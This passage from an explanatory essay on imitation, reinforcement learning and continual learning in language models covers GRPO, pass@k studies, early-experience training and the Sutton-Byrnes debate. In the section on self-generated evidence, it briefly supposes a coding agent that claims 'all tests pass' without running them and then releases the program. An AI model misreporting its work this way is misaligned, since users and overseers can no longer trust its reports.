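In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks an *intervention*, an action that someone sets from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. If the system gives A twice and A fails both times, the two formulas give very different probabilities that the test result was A.

| | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
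|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A | 90% | 50% |
| A fails | 75% | 25% |
| Gives A again | 96% | 25% |
| A fails again | 90% | 10% |

In the middle column, the system is more confident in A after each failed treatment than it was before, because choosing A multiplies the odds by nine and the failure divides them by only three.

Ortega and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated slot machine that had five levers. The best lever paid out three times in four, and the others once in four. The simulated expert knew the best lever and pulled it 60% of the time. When the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the wrong lever in two of the three runs they show. In one of these, it pulled the same bad lever in nineteen of twenty rounds and won five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several levers and then mostly pulled the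 best one in all three runs.

With this correction, the imitator draws a possible test result at random, according to the current probabilities, and does what the doctor would have done with that result. After A has failed once, it gives B with probability 0.7. Ortega and colleagues summarise the principle as "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

The same mistake affects methods that give a model the desired result as an input. When a traveller asked for a crossing within 15 minutes, the model recommended the shortcut over the sandbanks. Perhaps the only person in its records who crossed that quickly had gone at low tide. Entering "15 minutes" would then make the model continue as though the tide were low, although the request has no effect on the tide.

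### Why more records don't remove the delusion

Ortega and colleagues show how to train a system to treat its actions correctly if an expert is available. The system chooses a drug, and the doctor, who can see the test, then says what she would have given. The log loss applies to her answer, while the treatment continues with the system's choice. This resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger becomes less useful as the imitator gets closer to predicting the expert's actions perfectly, but the mistake caused by the expert's hidden information remains however capable the model is and however much data it has.

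This training isn't possible with only a file of records. If the system picks B for a patient who got A, the file doesn't show what would have happened next. One can't continue with the record of another patient who got B, because that patient's test may have been different. Even a file containing every possible sequence of treatments and outcomes would have this problem. The researchers conclude that one has to add assumptions about what the expert might have known, and in 2021 they wrote that how to do this was an open problem.

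The guarantee from Foster and colleagues assumes that the imitator sees everything the expert based her actions on, so it does not apply here.

### Which failures remain in language agents?

None of these experiments tested a language agent of the kind in use in 2025 and 2026. The bracket task comes closest to testing compounding error in such an agent. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem of self-generated evidence only with an imaginary conversation, in which a fast-food assistant keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has told it that the menu is tacos. The effects of scale and recovery examples on current agents therefore have to be partly inferred.

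There is some evidence from 2025 that errors still build up. Li and colleagues had agents choose actions in a simulated shop, and those actions succeeded less often in the real shop than actions the agents chose there directly. The errors came from the world model that simulated the shop rather than from an imitator, but they accumulate in a similar way.

A larger model trained on more text should make fewer mistakes at each step. In the worst case, cutting the error rate ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the bound for a 100-step task from 10 to 1, but the bound reaches 10 again at 316 steps. A tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore allows tasks only about three times as long, compared with ten times as long if mistakes are easy to undo.

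A model trained on examples of recovery can undo its mistakes more easily, and ordinary text contains many such examples. A programmer's log, for instance, may show a failed command, the error message and the corrected command. Fine-tuning only on clean solutions leaves out these recoveries. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier words, so it encounters situations created by its own mistakes.

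Scale is a less reliable fix when a system copies the wrong cause, because the system can improve its predictions by relying more on a misleading cue. The text an agent reads always includes its own earlier actions, much as the Pong screen always showed the previous move. A better score on held-out text therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will work better, so developers have to test it on the task itself.

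According to Ortega and colleagues, mistaking its own words for evidence has little effect on an agent when its observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Suppose a coding agent writes "all tests pass" without having run the tests. In the logs it trained on, programmers who wrote this had usually run them, so the agent's most likely next step is to release the program. Running the tests first would put a real result in the log. Without one, a larger model has no better evidence about the program than a smaller one. If developers later add logs with untested claims to the training data without marking which words the model wrote, the next model will learn from those claims as though a programmer had checked them.

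## Does training on its own attempts make a language model learn from experience?

A file of records can't correct a coding agent that writes "all tests pass" without running any tests. Reinforcement learning can correct it, because a training program can run the tests and score the agent's work. Such scores come mainly from people's ratings, automatic checks, and environments where the model uses tools. In each case the model makes its own attempts and its weights change as a result, at least until training ends. The cases differ in how much the world responds to an attempt and in what checks the response.

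In training with human ratings, people compare or score a model's answers. Developers usually train a second model to predict these judgments, so that it can rate far more answers than people could read. Suppose a model advises a blood test for a feverish patient. Nobody orders the test, so the rating depends on how sensible the advice looks, and approval is the only consequence the model learns about. Silver and Sutton would say the rater is prejudging the result, like the expert who scores a cake recipe without baking it.

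An automatic check, such as running the model's code against a set of tests, scores an attempt without relying on anyone's opinion. But the result is only a pass or a fail, and then the attempt is over. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this gives a model no chance to revise its work after feedback.

When an agent with tools searches, reads the results and searches again, its actions affect what it sees next. This meets all four conditions for experience while training lasts, and it fits Silver and Sutton's definition well. But the reward often comes only at the end, for a correct final answer, so training may never require the agent to predict what its searches will return.

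### One update from four attempts

Many developers use a method called *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

score of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 6. It gives 25% to the right answer, 102, 50% to 112 and 25% to 92. In four attempts it answers 102, 112, 112 and 92, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct attempt therefore scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

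The training program then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its score. With a step size of 1 and the updates averaged over the four attempts, the model's raw score for "102" rises by 0.43, while its raw scores for "112" and "92" fall by 0.29 and 0.14.

| Answer | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (right) | 25% | 39% |
| 112 | 50% | 38% |
| 92 | 25% | 22% |

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, a failed attempt changes nothing, but here the wrong answers become less likely because they did worse than the group. In a real task, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens, all with the same score, so a sound step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. In one training run described below, the method stopped pushing up the probability of a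 token from a successful attempt once it had risen by 28%, until the model had made new attempts.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify this as a blind spot, since the model learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time.

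### Can a model learn to solve problems it never solved before?

Because of this blind spot, training might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Yue and colleagues tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these figures to 80% and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

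They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

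Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model could solve given enough attempts fell by about 43. Another pair of models was tested on thirty competition problems. Given enough attempts, the original model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

A model given enough attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes on these competition problems. Of the six cases they could judge, five contained at least one valid solution. They also checked whether the gap between the models arose only because the trained model's output had become less varied. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original's narrowed the gap slightly but did not close it.

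Imitation, by contrast, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. *Distillation* is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, and a distilled model of the same size solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts. This is awkward for Sutton, because records of another system's reasoning gave the model new abilities, while practice with feedback mostly changed how it used the abilities it had. The practised model may still have learned from experience. Someone who knows two ways across a river and finds by trying them that the ferry is faster has learned from experience. Yue and colleagues tested for discovery, which is more demanding.

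Their training runs were also short, and they studied open models of up to 32 billion weights. Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run on a 14-billion-weight model that raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion, since it would amount to one problem in a test of thirty.

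Cai and colleagues used a few dozen worked solutions to help a model learn from its own attempts at hard problems. They first let the model try each problem up to 256 times to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to twenty of these, and the weaker model trained on them before returning to GRPO. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than in the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

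Agents with tools may be different, because some tasks require them to find things out in sequence. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find out who the director is before it can search for their nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used 200 search questions to train two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and the other on expert examples. They gave the original model and both trained versions 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed linked searches. The original model solved 77, the version trained on expert examples solved 73, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81.

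Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, and they attribute this to its own exploration, since both versions trained on the same 200 questions. But a difference of four questions in a hundred is small. The comparison is also uneven, because the reinforcement learner produced about 16,000 attempts, with eight per question in each of ten passes through the set, while the imitator had 200 examples.

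*KARL* (2026), a paper on another search agent, reports a larger effect. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the question, though, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original models often caught up only after tens or hundreds. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the result depends on how close a model already is to solving the task. On that view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, and may produce new abilities at the edge of its competence.

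### Does practice carry over better than imitation?

Someone who has learned by trial and error might also cope better when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an 11-billion-weight model that reads text and images. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RL is reinforcement learning.) In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points, then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule.

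| Success under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text (per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from pictures (per step) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The gains from reinforcement learning are modest, and the losses from fine-tuning are nearly total in two cases. A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% looks more like a model that has stopped using the instructions than one with poor spatial reasoning. If every training prompt specifies compass points, a model can fit the data perfectly while ignoring that part of the prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. It attributes much of the apparent memorisation to prompts that never varied, and finds that fine-tuning can match or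 beat reinforcement learning on its decision-making tasks when the prompts vary and the examples include worked reasoning.

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples before starting reinforcement learning, and found that the model needed this step to produce answers in a consistent format. They therefore did not compare practice alone with imitation alone either.

The amount of data may matter as much as the method. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained by reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each problem, whereas a model trained by imitation usually sees one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one solution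 per problem did worse.

When Hou and colleagues used about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the reinforcement learner had produced, fine-tuning performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. When they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match the reinforcement learner's total number of attempts, the two methods performed equally well. They suggest that the incorrect solutions helped because many contain good intermediate steps. GRPO makes those steps less likely whenever the final answer is wrong. Larger collections also contained more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often in other subjects.

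Imitation scored higher than reinforcement learning when the researchers also chose the source of the solutions carefully. The best mixture for Qwen2.5-7B took 10% of its solutions from a larger model and 90% from the version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6, about the same as reinforcement learning at 42.5.

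The winning imitator learned mostly from records of what a copy of the same model did after reinforcement learning, which somebody still had to run to get those records. Hou and colleagues make a good case that log loss is not what stops imitators from generalising, but a weaker one that a model can do without anyone's trial and error.

Some of the test scores are also hard to interpret. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve sets, offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing would score about 10%. A model fine-tuned on single solutions from the larger model scored 1.1%, so the grader must often have failed to parse its answers. Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning on such tests may come from better-formatted answers.

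*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, in this case for models that handle images, and narrows the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. Hou and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as in effect selecting problems of medium difficulty. GRPO's formula does this automatically. Problems the model always solves or always fails have no effect on it, and the scores are largest in size, on average, when half of the attempts succeed.

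### Learning from what happens, without a reward

All of these methods depend on somebody being able to mark the work. Many websites give no such mark. A booking form may go through with the wrong date in it, and the agent that filled it in gets a page of thanks. Yet the page is a consequence too, and so is an error message. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train agents on such consequences without any reward. (They are not the group that studied chess imitators.)

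Their method starts from an expert's records. For each recorded situation, the model proposes several actions other than the expert's, a program carries them out, and the results go into the agent's training data. For example, if the expert entered a valid date, the model might try an invalid one and get an error. The researchers use these results in two ways.

In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action:

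loss = −Σ ln P(next state | current state, action)

This is the sum over the world's responses that fine-tuning often leaves out, except that most of the actions are now the model's own. Afterwards the model trains on the expert's actions as usual. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of the expert's action and its own alternatives, then writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. In an online shop, it might note that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit, while the expert's choice of a $15 blue shirt is within it. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

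Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain imitation in eight environments. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of their three main models. They are success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the right answer.

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
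| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 51.6 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 19.4 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software tools) | 21.3 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| Tau-Bench (tools in several services) | 24.3 | 26.1 | 28.7 |
| SearchQA (answering by searching) | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment and with all three models, although the gain on SearchQA was sometimes under one point. World modelling helped most where actions have regular effects, as in the shop. Self-reflection did best at trip planning, where an agent must satisfy several constraints at once.

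The gains held in unfamiliar conditions. On household tasks unlike those in training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 63.3% of the time after imitation and 78.1% after world modelling. The agents also needed fewer demonstrations. In the shop, an agent trained on an eighth of the expert's records plus its own experiments did better than one that imitated all the records.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations would have helped if the agent had never tried anything. They had the 8-billion-weight model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, then trained it on those reasons. Its success rate fell from 47.3% to 25.0% in the shop and from 80.5% to 74.2% in the household. Self-reflection had raised these rates to 58.2% and 85.2%. The researchers suspect that the ungrounded reasons contained invented facts. In another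 control, they trained the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own, again without the results. The model did better than with imitation but worse than with either new method, and training soon became unstable.

These comparisons are some of the best evidence that a language model can learn from the consequences of its own actions, because the good explanations differ from the harmful ones in whether the model saw what happened. World modelling also provides the ground truth that Sutton found missing in language models. He told Patel that making a model of the world provides it because "you predict and then you see what happens", and here what the model sees is the next page of the shop.

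The agent's experience is still limited. It tries each alternative for only one step, from a situation the expert reached, so it doesn't learn what to do ten clicks after a mistake. The expert's actions also remain the standard, as in DAgger, so self-reflection will produce reasons for the expert's choice even when an alternative was better.

Rewards can correct this where they exist. In three of the environments, Zhang and colleagues followed each kind of training with GRPO. Agents that had started with early experience finished ahead of those that had started with imitation. In all three environments, applying GRPO to a model with no supervised stage gave the worst results, and the training was unstable. This is probably partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In the shop, two of the three models had succeeded 0.0% of the time before any training on the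 task, so nearly every group of their attempts would have been all failures.

### Do human records help or get in the way?

The failure of GRPO on an unprepared model supports Patel's reply to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, that reinforcement learning needs a human prior to get started. The supervised stage is not always necessary, though. Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B straight after pretraining, and the model improved quickly at mathematics. But it could already solve one problem in ten before the reinforcement learning began, because it had learned from human writing.

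Go is the usual counterexample. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a program called AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

This is unsurprising, because log loss also rewards predicting people's mistakes. The result also shows that human records are not needed to reach the highest level of play in Go. But the human-trained network never went on to learn from its own games, so the comparison doesn't show whether a player that begins with human records and then practises ends up worse than one that never saw them, which is the question that matters for language models.

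Results from Go may not carry over to language. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, but a language model chooses from far more tokens, so it needs pretraining before it can explore usefully. Yue and colleagues call the prior this gives the model a "double-edged sword", because it also keeps the model close to the text it was trained on. Most outputs that depart from the prior are nonsense and earn no reward.

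This gives Sutton's "bitter lesson" argument a mechanism it otherwise lacks. He told Patel that language models are partly an example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computing power, but are also a way of putting in human knowledge. Adding more knowledge makes them better, which "feels good", so researchers keep doing it. But the supply is limited to what is on the internet, while a system that learns from experience can keep producing data. He therefore expects such systems to overtake language models.

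Sutton argues from history against starting with human knowledge, and he admits that he is speculating when he blames the psychology of researchers. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the model, as well as the researchers, can become limited by the human knowledge it starts with. Cai and colleagues' remedy also closely fits Sutton's account, because they added more worked solutions when practice stopped extending what the model could do.

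Patel answers by comparing pretraining data to fossil fuels, a comparison he credits to "Ilya". Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He agrees that a method that doesn't start from human data will probably win eventually, and claims only that the first very capable systems may need to start from it. The historical record can't settle whether Sutton or Patel is right, because they predict the same long-run outcome on this point. The early-experience results and Cai and colleagues' teacher examples favour Patel for now, at least with models of this size.

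Patel also states, on Sutton's behalf, the objection that even a language model trained by reinforcement learns in "human furnished playgrounds", where people have chosen the skills and built the tests. This objection seems weak by itself, because people also invented Go and wrote its rules, and AlphaGo Zero still counts as a success for learning from experience.

Go and real-world tasks differ in how much experience each piece of human work produces. One set of rules gave AlphaGo Zero as many games as its developers had the computing power to run, against an opponent that improved whenever it did. A developer who wants an agent to book flights, repair servers and prepare tax returns needs a separate environment for each task, usually with its own way of marking the work. Zhang and colleagues note that most real tasks still lack reliable simulators and ways to start again after a failure.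 If engineers have to build every environment by hand, experience becomes as hard to scale as human text. An agent in a real office would not need a simulator, but it would have to learn from results that nobody has marked, and its weights normally no longer change once it is deployed.

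## Can a system built by imitation go on learning after training?

An interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether it would be enough to change a few of a model's weights while people use it. He replied that changing weights was how the model had formed its concepts. He wants that process to continue after release.

Patel had already argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, in October 2025, that models show something like human continual learning within their *context window*, the text a model can take in at once. This ability emerged by itself because training rewarded models for using long passages. Patel suspects that if information could pass from one window to the next, models might learn to carry lessons over too.

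In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a system whose weights stay fixed can learn only a limited amount from its context, however much context it is given.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's example is a deep Q network, a reinforcement learning program that learns Atari games from scratch. It plays Breakout and gets better over a million steps, while engineers train a second network to predict its moves. They then freeze the second network's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks the second network won't keep improving over the next ten million moves, so it won't end up playing far better than the first network did over those million steps.

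The teacher improved because a program kept changing its weights, and each change built on earlier ones. The imitator can't change its weights, so it would have to reproduce this process in its *activations*, the temporary numbers a network calculates while processing an input. In effect, it would have to simulate another network, and the rule for updating it, for millions of steps.

An ideal imitator could go on learning after training. If it could search through every possible program, it would find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it. But real training only searches through the possible weights of one network and settles on those that come closest to matching the teacher's behaviour. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would do after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps. He allows that in-context learning may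 imitate a few updates, so a model might match what human experts could work out in a minute, but not in a century.

This argument is more about frozen weights than imitation. In the comments under his post, Byrnes extends it to reinforcement learning before release, which also ends with the weights frozen. One commenter blamed the *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, arguing that a network that carried a very large internal state from step to step could store its progress there. Byrnes agreed this was possible in principle, but doubted that training would ever find such a solution or that it would be practical to run. If he is right, his argument supports Sutton's complaint about fixed weights, but gives no reason to avoid starting from human records.

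### The textbook thought experiment

Byrnes also imagines a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asks it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

The concepts of linear algebra, such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, depend on one another. Most sentences in a textbook connect one of these concepts to another, so they mean nothing to a reader who knows neither. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that meant nothing to her at first makes sense after a few weeks, but the model's weights are the same every time it reads the page.

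A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed for this token and earlier ones, but information never moves back down the stack. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 60 layers and needs six of them to understand a new concept once it has understood the concepts it builds on. The model can then understand a chain of at most ten new concepts before it produces its next word, however many textbooks are in its context window.

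A commenter replied that writing gets around this limit. When a model writes a sentence, results from its top layers become text, which then becomes input to its bottom layers. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, its early layers can use that explanation next time, leaving the other layers free to work on eigenvectors. Models that reason at length before answering already benefit from this.

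Byrnes answered that these notes are just more textbook material. The books in the context window already contain explanations by good teachers. If the model can't understand those in one pass through its layers, he sees no reason why it should do better with its own. He thinks a student's notes work differently because she learns while writing them. If she could send them to herself before she started the subject, they wouldn't save her much time.

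The exchange is mainly about what a written explanation can do. In the invented example, a note helps only if it explains the tenth concept in terms the model has already learned, so that the model needs six layers instead of 60 and doesn't have to work through the other nine concepts first. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one fails. He agrees that current models are bad at this, but doubts that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a whole new field of mathematics.

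Writing also conveys little information. Each token from Apertus's vocabulary can carry at most 17 bits, so a thousand-token note holds at most 17,000 bits of what the top layers computed.

Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment. He supports his prediction by pointing to the money companies spend on pretraining data, and to reports that models struggle with unusual private code and haven't invented useful new concepts in mathematics. These observations date from March 2026 and may not hold for later models. They also have other explanations. For example, a company would buy more training data even if its models learned well from context, because knowledge in the weights doesn't take up space in the context window.

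Another commenter objected that models already do programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that a person would have to learn something while doing them. Byrnes replied that someone who had spent a hundred years reading code day and night could do such jobs without learning anything. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test with ordinary work, since the model could succeed by using what it already knew. The linear algebra experiment would avoid this problem, because its designers would know what the model had never seen.

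### Training on records of learning

Some researchers have tried to do what Byrnes says is impossible. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did as it learned, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, including the earlier rewards.

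This is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the history runs across many attempts at the same task. Suppose the river file contained each newcomer's first twenty journeys in order. Someone takes the bridge, tries the ferry, finds it faster and keeps taking it. In another town the bridge is faster, and people switch from the ferry to the bridge. To predict these choices well, a learner has to use the journey times to predict the switch. Placed in a new town with its weights frozen, the learner may then try both routes and settle on the faster one.

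Laskin and colleagues report that this happened in several simulated environments. One was a dark room, laid out as a nine-by-nine grid, where the agent knew its own position but not the goal's. It had 20 steps per attempt and received a reward when it reached the goal. Over repeated attempts, the frozen transformer got better at new tasks, and it learned them from less data than the algorithm it had imitated did.

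The researchers also trained a transformer only on records of experts who had finished learning, and compared it with the one trained on learning histories. Both were tried on a slot machine with ten levers. The rewards were under odd-numbered levers 95% of the time during training, and under even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. The transformer trained on learning histories coped better with the change, while the one trained on experts did poorly even on the arrangement used in training. Like Lampinen's passive agents, the transformer that had imitated a learner could find things out for itself.

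The agent had very little left to find out, though. The dark room has 81 squares, so an agent that finds the goal has learned at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. A harder version, with an invisible key and an invisible door, has 6,561 possible arrangements, or about 12.7 bits. The algorithm the transformer imitated on the slot machine only needs to remember how often it has pulled each lever and the lever's average payout, twenty numbers in all. A transformer can easily track these in its activations. Imitating how all of a deep Q network's weights change over a million steps is a much larger task.

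Byrnes considers this research misleading. He says it doesn't distinguish between learning useful things from a teacher and learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, you may need only two, because you saw what worked. So learning faster than the teacher doesn't show that an imitator has learned how to learn. As an easy test, he proposes stopping the recording while the teacher is still improving, training the imitator on the incomplete history, and seeing whether the imitator's score rises above any in the records.

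He had found no paper reporting a success on this test. One commenter offered a later system as a counterexample, because a graph seemed to show the imitator far outscoring its teacher. After discussion, he agreed that the imitator had probably also trained on later games, which the graph left out and in which the teacher played better. He also pointed to OmniRL, which trains on many automatically generated tasks and then adapts to quite different ones. He said it still doesn't do better than a decent reinforcement learning agent trained on the task itself.

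The research shows that a system with fixed weights can experiment, remember the results and act on them, and that it can acquire this skill purely by imitation. Sutton's remark that the weights never change is not evidence against this. But none of these results shows an imitator continuing to improve past the point where its teachers stopped.

### Can notes replace new weights?

Most jobs don't require inventing a field, and the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context windows and good notes can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. After each task, an agent would write a few short memories that always stay in its context window, such as a company's preferred language, and longer documentation to look up when needed.

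Suppose the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and the agent does ten tasks a day. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the window fills up after

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a new model, which could inherit the notes and shorten them. If each task adds only 100 tokens, the context window takes 500 days to fill. This would cover Sutton's example of a new employee who must learn what particular clients like.

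According to the essay, current models aren't very good at this. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what a fresh copy would already know. It also has to ignore notes that don't apply. The essay suggests training both skills by having a model write notes at the end of a task, giving them to a new copy, and rewarding the model for how well the copy does on similar and unrelated tasks. Its author had not tried this method.

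Byrnes would say that such notes hold information, not knowledge. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. A rule about the safe energy of a pulsed laser would be no use to someone who doesn't know what a laser is. The essay's position is partly the same, since it predicts that only new generations of models will bring real gains in intelligence.

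Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared how people and language agents that keep notes change over repeated games. They collected 709 games from 32 people, mostly graduate students, who had not recently played the game they were given. The games were Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge. Each has a tempting but shortsighted strategy, such as flipping as many discs as possible in Othello. Four language agents played the same games and collected lessons from earlier games, but their weights were not trained on those games.

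Nearly all the human players improved. As they went on, all twelve Four in a Row players more often chose the move a solving program rated best. Ten of the eleven Othello players got better at positions where the choice mattered most, and all nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. The weakest result was for keeping one's options open in Othello, where seven of eleven improved, close to what chance would produce. The agents sometimes improved for a while but usually lost their gains.

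The win rates are less flattering to the people.

| Games won, first ten → last ten | Four in a Row | Othello | CircleCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (median) | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 20% |
| EvolveR | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| CEL, EvoTest and ReasoningBank | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

For the agents, "last ten" means games 66 to 75. People played about 22 games each on average, and some may have played as few as eleven, in which case nine of their games count in both the first ten and the last ten. The evidence that people learned comes from the quality of their moves, since their opponents were too strong for win rates to show much.

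The agents often wrote good notes but did not always apply them. By its fiftieth game of CircleCat, the agent CEL had written that it should close off routes shared by several escape paths. It then waited until the cat was next to the edge, and lost. It added about 2,000 characters or tokens to its notes (the unit isn't stated) and lost the next game in almost the same way. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learn the vocabulary of strategy more readily than the procedures needed to apply it.

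This seems to support Byrnes, but the agents also had trouble picturing the board. In one game of Four in a Row, CEL announced a winning move after miscalculating where its piece would land. An agent that can't reliably picture the board will play badly whatever it has learned, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure came from the notes. The study also didn't include models trained directly on the games, so it doesn't show whether changing the weights would have fixed the problem.

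### Putting new text into the weights

The obvious alternative is to keep training a model while people use it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that two models from Cursor, which makes a programming editor, already do this to some extent. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the model once on the whole batch. He counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

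Updating a model from one person's data is harder. A change that fits a new example can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Patel has heard from researchers that the most naive approach, fine-tuning a model on everything it observes, doesn't work well. He suggests making fine-tuning a tool the model can call, and rewarding the model when this helps it solve problems too long for its context window.

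Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the system learn these sizes, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, as in *continual backprop*, an algorithm he helped develop, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) leave the original weights unchanged and add a small correction called a *LoRA adapter*, which is the product of two thin tables of numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. An adapter of the size they used for such a layer needs only two tables, each with 8 × 1,000 numbers, or 16,000 numbers in total. A separate network reads a document and produces the adapter in under a second. The model can then answer questions about the document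 without having the text in its context window.

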